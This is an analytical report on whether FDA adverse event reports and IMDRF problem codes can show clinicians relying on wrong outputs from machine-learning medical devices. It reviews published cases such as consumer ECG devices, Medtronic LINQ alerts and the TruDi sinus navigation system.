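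The study's numbers can also be used to estimate how many reports would have to be missing. If use problems really cause harm in 13.3% of cases, the same share as the device problems in the sample, then the 10 harmful ones would come from about 75 use problems, 65 of them harmless. The sample contains 8 harmless ones, so 57, or roughly seven out of eight, would have gone unreported. That doesn't seem many across 25 products and almost seven years, given how easily people choose a wrong setting, notice it and correct it without telling anybody.

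Some companies do report harmless mistakes, however. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes 275 MAUDE reports on a blood glucose monitor made by DarioHealth, of which 231 were labeled "malfunction". Many of these attributed the event to user error, and in one, the user had relied on an expired cartridge of test strips. The figure of a tenth in the example may therefore be too low for some manufacturers.

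But this also shows that one company's reporting habits could determine whether use problems appear dangerous. Lyell and colleagues excluded glucose meters because they found no evidence that the meters themselves used machine learning. If the sample had included one such product with 50 harmless use problems, 10 of 68 use problems (15%) would have involved harm, and the relative risk would have been 1.1 instead of 4.2.

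Reports from other sources suggest that use problems are more common than 7%. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, a systematic review, cites an audit of the UK National Patient Safety Agency that attributed 29.3% of device incidents to inappropriate use and another 12.3% to lack of training. The audit can't be used to estimate the true figure for ML devices, because it covered medical devices in general and its reports lacked detail about causes. But it makes it more plausible that MAUDE greatly undercounts use problems.

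The difference also appeared in England, where the FDA's reporting rules do not apply, which is the strongest reason to think it might be at least partly real. But a milder version of the same selection probably occurs wherever reporting is voluntary, because people are more likely to report a slip that hurt someone.

### Harm can change the label

Selection affects which events enter the database, and an event's outcome may also affect how people explain it once it is there. *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden* looked at incident reports before and after investigation. At first, technical factors seemed to be behind the incidents that harmed patients, but after investigation, human error seemed to be behind more of the harm. The researchers warned that their sample was very small, but the finding bears directly on the 4.2 figure. If people investigate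 harmful events more thoroughly, and thorough investigation tends to uncover a human mistake, harmful events will more often be classified as use problems. A harmless event with the same causes might keep its first label, "device malfunction", because nobody looked further.

Manufacturers have reason to prefer calling an event a use problem rather than a device problem. On the RACP podcast, the academic lawyer Rita Matulonyte explained that in Australia and elsewhere, an injured patient can hold a manufacturer liable by proving that the device was defective, without having to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A company therefore has more at stake when someone was hurt, and it may write its reports to the FDA with such a lawsuit in mind.

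Lyell and colleagues noticed that manufacturers who blamed use error tended to dismiss any contribution from the device. One exception, a maker of radiotherapy planning software, said that its device had worked as designed but that it would consider making the device easier to use. The coders relied partly on the root cause given by the reporter, so a company's view could directly affect how the study classified an event.

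Only ten use problems were harmful, so relabelling a few would noticeably change the relative risk. If three of the ten were really device problems, it would be 3.3, and if five were, it would be 2.6. Eliminating the difference would take a lot of relabelling, so biased labels are a weaker explanation than missing reports, though both could easily contribute.

### What the ratio can tell a reader

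Among the 266 events, those the team classed as use problems involved harm about 4.2 times as often as those it classed as device problems. Macquarie University describes this carefully in one part of an article, where it says that human factors were proportionally more common in events with harm (10 of 43) than in those without (8 of 223). The same article quotes Lyell as saying that problems with use "were more likely to lead to patient harm". That is true of the reports, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about what happens in hospitals.

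More than half of the use reports describe harm to a patient, so they are a good place for somebody with limited time to look for accidents that better design or training could prevent. The device reports still matter, since they contain 33 of the 43 harms.

A hospital can't use the ratio to estimate how likely a patient is to be harmed when a clinician uses an ML device, because MAUDE has no usage figures. Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that such reporting also rarely separates the AI component from the hardware, the data and the user. The ratio doesn't show that a given user error is more dangerous than a given device fault. To test that, researchers would need a record of both kinds of problem that included the harmless ones, for example from observers who noted everything that went wrong while a device was in use.

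The ratio of 4.2 is even less informative about automation bias. Eleven of the 18 use problems concerned what users fed into the device or how they set it up, so most involved operating the device rather than believing its answers. A case in which a clinician accepted a wrong answer from a properly used device would probably be counted among the 25 algorithm errors, which are device problems. Each additional case like this that harmed a patient would raise the harm rate for device problems and lower the ratio.

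## Do any reports show a person relying on a wrong result?

To show that someone relied on a wrong result, a report has to describe both what the device displayed and what the person did about it. Four questions make the cases easier to compare:

- Was the output wrong?
- Did the person act on it, or fail to act because of it?
- Did they have other information that contradicted it?
- Would they have acted differently without it?

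A case looks like automation bias only if the person had, or could easily have got, information that contradicted the wrong output. Without that information, a careful person could also have followed it.

Published accounts rarely include answers to all four questions. The cases below come from the 2023 study by Lyell and colleagues and from a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). None clearly shows a clinician acting on a wrong algorithm output. The clearest account of reliance comes from a patient, who trusted a result that may well have been correct.

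### "Normal sinus rhythm" during a heart attack

In five events in the 2023 study, people used a consumer electrocardiogram (ECG) device while having a heart attack, and each time it displayed "normal sinus rhythm". The device looks for several kinds of irregular heartbeat. A heart attack is a different problem, in which a blocked artery deprives the heart muscle of blood, and the heart can keep a normal rhythm during one. The manufacturer made this point in one of the reports. The device may therefore have correctly reported the heart's rhythm, which was all it measured.

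One of the five wrote that an artery had been completely blocked, that the device "said nothing was wrong" and that "I delayed going because of this". Hardly any other published account is so direct. The user gives the output as the reason for waiting, which implies that they would have gone sooner without it. They presumably also had symptoms that suggested a problem. This user knew more about the decision than any manufacturer could, although people who have suffered lasting damage may be inclined to blame a device.

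Another user got the same reassuring result, called an ambulance two minutes later and was having a major heart attack. Of the other three, one did not delay seeking care, one may have, and what the last one did is unknown. The users probably responded differently to the same result because some gave more weight to their symptoms.

The manufacturer called these events use errors because the device's instructions did not present it as a way to detect heart attacks. Lyell and colleagues do not name the product, but AliveCor's *Instructions for Use for KardiaMobile Card (AC-021)* warns users of a similar device, a consumer ECG, that a heart attack can occur with any ECG result and that the card does not check for one. A person with chest pain may not remember the difference between a rhythm problem and a blocked artery, even if the company explained it clearly.

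The delay closely fits the definition of an omission error, even though the device had no means of flagging a heart attack. It could therefore be automation bias even though the algorithm made no error. The case is not evidence about clinicians, who should know what a normal rhythm rules out.

Two other reports describe consumers whose results do seem to have been wrong. One person had a panic attack after an ECG device mistakenly indicated atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm. Another became pregnant while using a contraceptive app that had wrongly predicted when she would ovulate. She probably relied on the prediction, since that is the app's purpose, although the published description doesn't mention it. Contraception can also fail when the prediction is right. If she did rely on the prediction, she may have had no evidence against it, and her trust would have been reasonable.

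### Wrong results with no account of the clinician's decision

One report concerns software that uses a CT scan to estimate fractional flow reserve, a measure of how much a narrowing in a coronary artery restricts blood flow. A value of 1 means no restriction, and cardiologists commonly treat 0.80 or less as significant. For a heart attack patient, the software gave 0.83 for one artery and 0.92 for another. A second analysis gave less than 0.50 for the first and 0.74 for the second. Doctors did more tests and an emergency procedure to open the narrowed arteries.

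The first result was almost certainly wrong, but the reporter did not say whether it affected the patient's care. A doctor might have postponed treatment because of it, or might have distrusted it from the start, given the heart attack, and so asked for the second analysis. The report is therefore good evidence of an algorithm error but almost no evidence about whether anyone relied on the result.

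An anonymous reporter complained that insulin-dosing software lowered patients' blood sugar too aggressively, with rates of change double those at other hospitals. According to the reporter, some patients needed intubation (a breathing tube) and one died. Staff were presumably giving roughly the doses the software recommended, or it could not have had this effect. But the reporter described no individual case, and the manufacturer could not confirm the events. The software may also have been lowering blood sugar as fast as its designers intended, in which case the dispute is about their choice of treatment, not a miscalculation.

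In some of the 11 near misses in the 2023 study, users recognised that software had calculated an overdose of insulin or radiation and stopped it. We can't tell from the number of near misses how often clinicians catch such errors, because a clinician who accepts a slightly excessive dose may never find out it was wrong.

The same difficulty affects a report about Sonio Detect, software that labels fetal structures on ultrasound images. According to Reuters, somebody reported to the FDA in June 2025 that the algorithm was "faulty" and associated structures with the wrong body parts. The report mentioned no harm to a patient. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, replied that the report "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA had not asked for any action. Whoever wrote the report had evidently recognised that the labels were wrong, and a sonographer who believed them would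 have had no reason to file one.

### Missing alerts from heart monitors

Medtronic's LINQ monitors are small devices implanted under the skin of the chest to record the heart's rhythm. Reuters found at least 16 FDA reports of these AI-assisted monitors allegedly failing to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None of the reports mentioned an injury.

The implant detects possible episodes and transmits them to remote servers, where the machine-learning part, AccuRhythm AI, removes atrial fibrillation and pause alerts that it classes as false. An episode can therefore be missed because the implant never detected it or because AccuRhythm AI discarded it. The FDA clearance summary in Innolitics' *Reveal LINQ Insertable Cardiac Monitor, LINQ II Insertable Cardiac Monitor* records no change to the implants when Medtronic added AccuRhythm AI.

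Medtronic's *LINQ II™ ICM ISW* warns that the AI may class a true episode as false and suppress it in the remote monitoring system. Medtronic's *AccuRhythm AI algorithms* reports that the AI preserves 99% of true atrial fibrillation alerts from the LINQ II and 98.2% from the Reveal LINQ. Out of 1,000 such alerts, a clinic would lose about 10 with the LINQ II and 18 with the Reveal LINQ.

A clinician who takes no action because the system suppressed an alert has made an omission error in the broad sense. It would be harsh to call this excessive trust, because the clinician has no reason to suspect that anything is missing unless the patient faints or another test reveals the problem. The AI saves time because staff no longer look at the alerts it removes. Medtronic estimates that this saves clinics about 401 hours a year of reviewing false alerts for every 200 LINQ II patients.

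Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the 16 incidents. It told Reuters that it had reviewed all of them, that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm and that no patient had been harmed. It attributed some of the others to the way the system displayed data, not to the AI, and declined to explain every incident fully.

"User confusion" could mean a clinician overlooked an episode on the screen. It could also mean a clinician saw an empty list and assumed the patient's heart was normal, which would be much closer to automation bias. Even for the one miss that Medtronic accepts, the public account does not show whether the implant or the AI caused it, or what anyone did as a result.

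### Mistakes that began with the user

In some reports that look like cases of misplaced trust in software, the error came from a person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, someone working from home on a radiotherapy plan, using a laptop with a small screen, clicked on the wrong function and accidentally moved the target area. The reviewer approved the plan without noticing, and the patient's first treatment went to the wrong place. The reporter described no ill effects.

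Staff acted on a wrong plan, but nothing suggests that the algorithm erred. It planned treatment for the target that the user had accidentally set. The reviewer may have assumed that a plan produced by the software must be sound, a form of automation bias, but may equally have trusted a colleague or been in a hurry. A scan showing the tumour outside the target would have contradicted the plan, but the published account does not describe what the reviewer looked at.

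In another case, a cardiac ultrasound failed to show a serious leak in a patient's mitral valve because the user had set up their own imaging presets instead of using the manufacturer's. The missed leak delayed treatment and the patient later died, although nobody could say how much difference the delay made. The clinicians may have had other signs of the leak, such as breathlessness or a heart murmur, but the account includes none. The machine gave them an incomplete image, with no conclusion for them to accept.

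Harmful use problems can occur without excessive trust in software. In one case, a user relied too little on insulin-dosing software, giving the insulin it recommended but not the carbohydrate it recommended with it, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low. Following both recommendations would probably have prevented the harm. Similarly, a manual override in a radiotherapy system caused the software to model a patient's body as water, and the patient received 10% too much radiation.

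### Surgeons and the position of their instruments

Reliance is easier to see in surgical navigation, because surgeons use the display to decide where to move an instrument. In two events in the 2023 study, surgeons misplaced screws in a patient's spine during computer-guided operations.

In the first, a needle may have changed direction as it passed through soft tissue, so the system displayed a path different from the real one. The report attributed this to use error. In the second, inaccurate positioning led to a breach in part of a vertebra, while the device was reportedly working within its specifications. If either surgeon followed a wrong display, that was a commission error. But the needle's change of direction is only a possible explanation, and neither report describes what the surgeon saw or could check it against.

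Reuters focused on TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. It had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning in 2021. By then the FDA had received eight reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has since received at least 100, according to Reuters, with at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head.

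Reports rose from fewer than three a year to more than 20. But nobody has published the number of operations, and if surgeons used TruDi eight or nine times as often after 2021, that could account for the whole rise without any change in the risk per operation. Some reports may also describe the same incident.

The machine-learning features perform different functions from the part of the system that allegedly failed. Acclarent (2021) described two of them in its launch announcement. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on a CT scan taken before surgery, so that the system can alert the surgeon when an instrument approaches one. TruPath calculates the shortest valid route that does not cross bone.

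According to the clearance summary for TruDi's third version, reproduced by Innolitics, a pad generates a magnetic field that induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip. The system uses that current to calculate the tip's position and displays it on the scan. The summary specifies an accuracy of 2 mm and does not mention machine learning.

If an instrument appears in the wrong place, the more likely causes are therefore a sensor fault, poor calibration, a mismatch between the scan and the patient's head, or an ordinary software defect. Two recalls involved such faults. In November 2021, six weeks after the AI launch, Acclarent recalled 1,543 suction instruments because of incorrect calibration, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021). The second recall, in September 2023, concerned software that displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the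 wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the cause as a software design change.

Both notices list possible injuries, including leaks of the fluid around the brain, but neither reports that any occurred. The 2021 notice warns of harm "if the surgeon does not detect the accuracy error", which implies that the surgeon is expected to catch a wrong display. A surgeon who missed the error would have relied on a wrong output, but not one caused by a machine-learning algorithm.

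The machine-learning features could still contribute to an injury if an algorithm error led to an omission error by the surgeon. For example, if TruSeg labelled a structure incorrectly, the system might give no alert as an instrument approached it, and a surgeon relying on the alert might carry on.

Reports of inaccurate positions are common with sinus navigation in general. *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (Reyes Orozco, Ulloa and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,565 MAUDE reports from 2018 to 2022 and found 427 cases of imprecision, 23% of the device-related events. When Acclarent launched its AI features in late 2021, it described TruDi as the only ear, nose and throat navigation system with such technology, so many of the 427 cases probably involved products without it.

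Some of the surgeons in those reports clearly noticed a problem. The odds that the surgeon would abandon navigation were 1.5 times as high with imprecision as with other device problems. The odds of a brain fluid leak were 16.5 times as high, perhaps because other surgeons followed the display for too long. But there were only 14 leaks, and the 95% confidence interval for the leak figure runs from 3.66 to 74. Surgeons may also be more likely to question the navigation after a leak than after an operation that went well.

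### The two stroke cases

Two patients had strokes after sinus operations with TruDi in Texas, one in June 2022 and the other in May 2023. Both allege in lawsuits that the system's AI contributed to their injuries. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the cases are not independent evidence about the device.

The first patient alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", which supplies blood to the brain. A court order prevented Reuters from reviewing the records. If the lawyer described them accurately, they contain the surgeon's own account of what he believed, which device reports usually lack. But he could have believed this because the display was wrong, because no alert sounded, or because he misjudged his position for reasons unrelated to the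 software.

The second patient claims that the surgeon warned Acclarent about unresolved problems before it added AI, but Reuters could not establish whether he did. If he gave the warning, he had reason to be cautious about the display, which would strengthen a case for automation bias. The suit also claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. It isn't clear what that percentage measures, so a reader can't compare it with the 2 mm specification.

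The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026) covers the second operation and lists TruPath among the systems allegedly involved. The entry is based on the Reuters investigation and a Futurism article that cites it, so it adds no independent evidence that TruPath was involved.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Integra also said there was "no credible evidence" connecting either the navigation system or its AI to the alleged injuries. Integra is right that the reports do not establish a cause. The recalls show that TruDi could display an instrument in the wrong place, but they do not show that it did so in either operation.

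### The cases compared

No case clearly shows a clinician acting on a wrong algorithm output. The misplaced screws and the TruDi strokes come closest, but it is not clear in either case that an algorithm made the error. Lyell and colleagues published details of only some of their 266 events, so the rest could include a clearer case. In the table, "unknown" means that the answer is not in the published account.

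| Case | Was the output wrong? | Did the person act on it? | Did other information contradict it? | Would they have acted differently without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG user who delayed care | Perhaps not, since the rhythm may have been normal | Yes | Probably, the user's symptoms | Yes, by the user's account |
| Four other ECG users | Perhaps not | Two did not, one may have, one unknown | Probably, their symptoms | Unknown for two |
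| False alarm for atrial fibrillation | Yes | The user panicked | Unknown | Probably |
| Contraceptive app | Yes | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Coronary blood flow | Almost certainly | Unknown | Yes, a second analysis and perhaps the heart attack | Unknown |
| "Aggressive" insulin dosing | Alleged | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Overdoses caught as near misses | Yes | No | Users recognised the error | Not applicable |
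| Sonio Detect | Alleged | Unknown | The reporter recognised the error | Unknown |
| 16 Medtronic reports | In one case, by the company's count | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Radiotherapy target | Yes, because a user moved the target | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ultrasound presets | Incomplete, because of the user's settings | Apparently | Unknown | Unknown |
| Insulin without carbohydrate | No sign of it | Only in part | Unknown | Unknown |
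| Misplaced spinal screws | Possibly | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| TruDi strokes | Alleged | Alleged | Unknown | Unknown |

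## How do the official problem codes record a clinician who follows a wrong result?

No problem code describes a clinician who follows a wrong result. If software misses a pneumonia, its manufacturer can code the missed finding, the poor training data and the late diagnosis. But there is no code for a radiologist who saw signs of pneumonia and cleared the patient because the software had not flagged it. A coder could stretch a use-error code to cover her mistake, but each of those codes also covers quite different mistakes.

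FDA receives over two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Nobody can read every narrative, so anyone looking for a pattern across the whole database has to start with product names, keywords or codes.

### Seven groups of codes

The codes come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where the FDA and regulators from other countries develop common standards. FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes* explains that each FDA code corresponds to a single IMDRF code. IMDRF's guide for companies and hospitals, *Considerations for the selection of IMDRF Adverse Event Terminology* (2026), sets out the question each group of codes should answer. The last column of the table comes from FDA's *How to Code an MDR Adverse Event Report*.

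| Group | Letter | Question | Who must enter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device problem | A | What problem did people observe with the device? | Manufacturers, importers, user facilities |
| Component | G | Which part was involved, or may have been? | Manufacturers, importers, user facilities |
| Signs and symptoms | E | What symptoms or conditions did the patient develop? | Manufacturers, importers, user facilities |
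| Health impact | F | What were the consequences, such as a delay or an operation? | Manufacturers, importers, user facilities |
| Type of investigation | B | How did the manufacturer investigate? | Manufacturers |
| Findings | C | What did the investigation find? | Manufacturers |
| Conclusion | D | What was the root cause? | Manufacturers |

Only the manufacturer codes the root cause. A hospital that thinks its radiologist trusted the software too much has no field for coding that cause, but it can look for a suitable device-problem code or explain in the free text.

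Reporters should choose the most specific term that fits, and they can choose several from one group. The IMDRF says device-problem terms should be "factual and not speculative". This rule is easier to apply to a physical defect, such as a cracked tube, than to a radiologist's reasoning. A company that learns more later can correct its codes in a follow-up report.

### The codes for users and for AI

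The US National Cancer Institute maintains a thesaurus with an entry for every FDA code. The entries *Use of Device Problem* (2020) and *Human-Device Interface Issue* (2020) define the two general device-problem codes that concern users. Japan's device regulator, the PMDA, has translated the root-cause codes into Japanese in *Annex D 日本語訳*. CISMeF, a catalogue at Rouen University Hospital in France, reproduces the FDA's definitions of *Failure to Follow Instructions*, *Reasonably Foreseeable Misuse* and *Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Problem Identified*.

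| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Use of device problem (A23) | Someone failed to process, service or operate the device as the manufacturer recommends or as recognised best practice requires |
| Human-device interface problem (A22) | An act, or a failure to act, had a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the operator expected |
| Cause traced to user (D11) | The user caused all or part of the event. One of its subcodes is for unintended use errors |
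| Failure to follow instructions (D1101) | The user did not follow the manufacturer's instructions |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse (D1108) | Someone used the device in a way the instructions did not intend, but which may result from "readily predictable human behavior" |
| AI training/validation problem identified (C1010) | The investigation found a problem with the training or validation of AI, including machine learning |
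| Cause traced to AI training/validation process (D19) | The manufacturer concluded that such a problem was the root cause |

In its release notes for this year's codes, IMDRF (2026) lists no change to any of the seven.

The definition of the interface code is almost the same as the regulatory definition of a use error, so it could cover nearly any mistake. But its name suggests something much narrower, such as a confusing screen or an awkward control, so a company whose screen worked as designed would probably not think to use it.

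Examples in the IMDRF's guide show that similar behaviour can receive different codes. In one, a patient with a hip implant fell during intensive sport, which the instructions for use ruled out, and the implant broke. The guide codes the cause as failure to follow instructions. In another, a patient put too much weight on a healing leg, against the surgeon's orders, and the metal plate fractured. The guide codes that cause as reasonably foreseeable misuse. It doesn't explain why the codes differ, but the reason may be that the first patient disregarded the manufacturer and the second a surgeon.

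In both examples, the device-problem code describes the broken part. The same is true of a third example, in which a customer forced out the fuse holder of an electric scalpel and the scalpel would not turn on. The guide codes the problem as an activation failure and records the customer's action only in the root cause. A researcher who searched the device-problem codes for user mistakes would miss all three examples.

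### The missed pneumonia in the coding guide

Example 20 in the guide concerns software that flags suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays so that clinicians review those images first. The software did not flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The diagnosis came late, and the patient deteriorated and needed intensive care.

The manufacturer studied data from the device and the hospital and found that the training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses. As a result, the software classified certain opacities (cloudy areas on an X-ray) as normal variation when they could have been pneumonia. The guide assigns twelve codes to this case.

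| Group | Codes in the example |
|---|---|
| Device problem | False negative result (A090803) |
| Component | Computer software (G02008) |
| Type of investigation | Event history log review (B24); analysis of information provided by user or third party (B15) |
| Findings | AI training/validation problem identified (C1010) |
| Conclusion | Cause traced to AI training/validation process (D19) |
| Signs and symptoms | Pneumonia (E0733) |
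| Health impact | Misdiagnosis/misclassification (F13); delay to diagnosis (F04); delay to treatment (F05); disease progression (F30); exacerbation of existing condition (F07) |

These twelve codes describe the software and the patient well, but none records what the clinicians did with the image, although the IMDRF says that codes from all the groups together "provide a complete overview of the event and the related investigation".

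The software determines which images clinicians see first, so the unflagged X-ray may have sat unopened behind others while the patient got worse. Or a radiologist may have read it promptly but overlooked the opacity, or noticed the opacity and dismissed it because there was no flag. The guide's description fits all three cases, and the same twelve codes would apply to each.

The code "Misdiagnosis/misclassification" comes closest to describing a person's decision, but "misclassification" applies equally to the software. The guide also attaches the code to a sentence about the patient's deterioration that does not mention a doctor.

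The guide's description of the event doesn't mention a radiologist either, so there was nothing about her to code. Code B15 appears because the manufacturer had contact with the hospital. The IMDRF recommends that code for any exchange of information, from an interview to a set of images, so the code doesn't show whether the manufacturer asked how anyone had read the X-ray.

The codes can record more about someone who checks a wrong result than about someone who follows it. In the guide's Example 12, a patient's continuous glucose monitor displayed 9.0 mmol/L while a separate blood glucose meter displayed 21.0. The patient repeated the meter test and got 21.0 again. The guide codes that second test as a health impact, "IVD testing" (in vitro diagnostic testing). A researcher could infer from this code that somebody had doubted the monitor, but no code would have shown it if the patient had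 believed the monitor.

### A radiologist who saw the opacity

Suppose the hospital in the pneumonia example had also told the manufacturer that a radiologist opened the X-ray on the day of the scan, noticed the opacity and suspected pneumonia. Then she saw that the software had not flagged the image, attributed the opacity to the patient's COPD, and reported no sign of infection. She says she would have reported pneumonia without the software.

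This would be a much clearer case of automation bias than any of the published accounts, because the output was wrong, she followed it against evidence she had seen herself, and she said she would otherwise have decided differently. All twelve codes still apply, but it is difficult to decide what to add.

The code for failure to follow instructions would fit only if the software's instructions warned the radiologist not to treat a missing flag as evidence that the patient was well. Instructions for such software may well tell radiologists to examine every image, flagged or not, but she did examine the image and drew the wrong conclusion.

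Reasonably foreseeable misuse fits better. Automation bias is readily predictable human behaviour, and the software in the example is meant to put urgent images first. If the instructions limit it to that purpose, a radiologist who rules out pneumonia because the software did not flag an image is using it in a way the manufacturer did not intend. If the instructions present the software as an aid to diagnosis, she is using it as intended, and the subcode for an unintended use error would fit better.

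When a clinician follows a wrong result, the interface code is the device-problem code that fits by definition, because her decision had an outcome that neither she nor the manufacturer wanted. "Use of device problem" would require showing that she departed from the manufacturer's recommendations or recognised best practice.

A thorough coder could therefore keep the original twelve, add reasonably foreseeable misuse as a second root cause, and perhaps add the interface code. The guide allows more than one root cause, as in its catheter example, where the root causes are the design and a failed component.

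This coding would be an improvement, because a researcher could find this report by searching for those coded for both a problem with the AI's training and a user error. The same search would also return a report about a technician who positioned a patient badly and gave a poorly trained program an unusable image. The code for failure to follow instructions could even cover a radiologist who ignored a correct flag that the instructions required her to review. A report about her could then carry the same user code as one about a colleague who relied on the software too much, even though she relied on it too little.

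A company might also leave the radiologist out of the codes. In the guide's wheelchair example, a powered chair allegedly rolled into a busy junction by itself, and the investigation found that its brakes were overdue for maintenance. The IMDRF did not code the overdue maintenance because it was not directly related to the root cause. A manufacturer that considered biased training data to be the root cause could omit the radiologist's decision for the same reason. That would be a poor argument here, since she would have caught the pneumonia if she had trusted her own reading. But someone who saw only the codes would not know that the company had left anything out.

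### How often companies use the codes

An openFDA tally shows how often device-problem terms appeared in reports the FDA received from 7 June to 5 October 2026. It covers every kind of device, so most of the reports do not involve AI.

| Term | Uses |
|---|---|
| Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings | 250,506 |
| Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem | 71,178 |
| Appropriate Device Problem Term/Code Not Available | 13,293 |
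| Computer Software Problem | 10,231 |
| Use of Incorrect Control/Treatment Settings | 9,528 |
| Improper or Incorrect Procedure or Method | 7,248 |
| Use of Device Problem | 6,778 |

The most common term was the one for incorrect results. It is the general heading above "false negative result" and "false positive result", and reporters are supposed to choose a more specific term where one fits. When they choose only the heading, readers learn that a result was wrong but not in which direction. Many of these reports probably concern glucose monitors, which produce readings all day.

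No term for the human-device interface appears among the 100 most common. The 100th had 2,229 uses, so the interface code can't have had more than that.

Incorrect results appeared about 37 times as often as "Use of Device Problem". MAUDE has no usage figures, so these counts can't be converted to rates, and they don't show that devices go wrong 37 times as often as their users. For example, if people use one product 10 million times and it generates 1,000 reports, that is one report per 10,000 uses. If they use another 50,000 times and it generates 100 reports, that is one per 500 uses, or 20 times the rate with a tenth as many reports.

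A report with several codes counts once under each, so adding up the table's counts doesn't give the number of reports. The count for "Use of Device Problem" also leaves out any report that has only a more specific code, such as the one for wrong settings. If companies follow the IMDRF's examples, many events that they trace to a user will be counted as breaks, fractures or failures to switch on.

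The tally counts reports by the date the FDA received them, and some arrive months late, so it doesn't show what happened between June and October. Some codes are also provisional, because companies often have to report before they finish investigating.

The pneumonia case, in which the radiologist deferred to the software, could appear in this tally in several ways. A careful company would code it as a false negative, and a less careful one might choose the general term for incorrect results. A company that found its software met the accuracy stated on its label, and never asked about the radiologist, might choose the second term in the table, which means that it identified neither a device problem nor a use problem. That term is also common in the summaries that some companies file. A company that did know about the radiologist might decide that no suitable code was available.

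### Would a code for reliance help?

The IMDRF has added two codes for faults in an AI's training or validation, but it has no equivalent for a clinician who follows a wrong result. IMDRF (2023) explained in a training session that only national authorities and organisations, such as medical or patient associations, can request a change to the codes, and that the forum wants to limit changes to those that are absolutely necessary.

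The forum received 380 requests in its latest annual cycle and accepted 128 changes, according to IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update*. None of those changes added a device-problem or root-cause code. Requests for the next release were due by 1 September 2026, and IMDRF's *Adverse Events Terminology* form lists March as the publication month. Unless someone has already requested a reliance code, the forum is therefore unlikely to publish one before March 2028.

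The FDA could in principle act sooner, because its regulation, *Where can I find the reporting codes for adverse events* (2014), allows it to modify the codes or use additional ones. But the agency now sends manufacturers who want a new code to the IMDRF, and a separate American code would undo some of the work of matching its codes to the IMDRF's.

A reliance code would make cases easier to find, and a company that saw it on the list might be more likely to ask the hospital what the radiologist had been thinking. But the manufacturer would usually decide whether to use the code. A company facing a lawsuit might favor it because it moves part of the blame to the clinician. Another might avoid it because many such reports could suggest that its product encourages too much trust. The number of reliance codes could then depend more on companies' legal advice than on what clinicians did.

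Even an honest company would struggle to decide when to use the code. Suppose a program fails to flag 1,000 pneumonias. Without it, radiologists would have missed 200 of them, but with it they miss 300. If the company used the code whenever a radiologist agreed with the program, it would use it 300 times, although the program accounts for only 100 of those misses. If it used the code only when a radiologist admitted to deferring to the program, it might use it twice.

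A workable definition would have to leave out the clinician's motives. The code could apply when the output was wrong, the clinician saw it before deciding, and the decision agreed with it. Hospitals can often establish those facts, and recording them would satisfy the IMDRF's rule against speculation. If the IMDRF put the code in the device-problem group, hospitals could enter it as well as manufacturers, though hospitals send few of the reports. The code would give researchers a list of reports to read, but not a count of automation bias cases.

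Even with a reliance code, researchers would need a free-text account of the event, because the code would record only what the manufacturer had concluded. The FDA's human factors page notes that reporters often leave out details that would help explain an event, and it offers a model description. In that example, a nurse programming an extra dose on an infusion pump misunderstood the default settings and accepted the displayed concentration as the final dose, so the patient received three times too much. A similar account of the pneumonia case would need only one sentence: "Radiologist noticed an opacity, saw that the software had not flagged pneumonia, and reported the image as clear." With that sentence in the free text, a researcher could recognise the case even under the existing codes.

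## Can later studies tell what part the algorithm played?

Later studies can tell what part the algorithm played only some of the time. Since 2023, researchers and journalists have found between about 400 and 1,400 reports on AI devices, depending on how they searched. One team checked each report for whether the AI had contributed, and couldn't tell for a third of them. Most of the other studies counted reports by product or type of event without recording what users had done, so they could not have detected automation bias however many reports they collected.

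### Reports on AI devices that may not involve the AI

A search for AI devices also turns up reports of jammed parts and other ordinary faults. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues tried to separate such reports from those that might involve AI. They judged 108 of 429 reports (25%) potentially related to AI. Another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to decide, and the remaining 173 (40%) fell into neither group.

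If the AI played no part in any of the undecidable reports, it played a part in 25% of all reports. If it played a part in all of them, the figure is 60%. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because "potentially related" is a much weaker claim than a finding that the AI was a cause.

Setting the undecidable reports aside improves on the 2023 study by Lyell and colleagues, whose coders had to give every event one main category. But the newer study classified reports by the AI's possible role, not by what the user did. A report that a program missed a haemorrhage could count as potentially AI-related whether the doctor caught the miss, accepted it or never saw the result, so the newer study could not have detected automation bias.

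Reuters used a looser test and counted more reports. It found at least 1,401 filed between 2021 and October 2025, according to iTiger's *AI Integration in Hospitals Brings Risks of Surgical Errors and Misidentified Organs*. At least 115 of them, or 8%, cited problems with software or algorithms. One summary of the investigation says the reports "involve 1,357 AI devices", but that is almost certainly the number of devices on the FDA list that Reuters used, since other studies found reports for only a few dozen devices.

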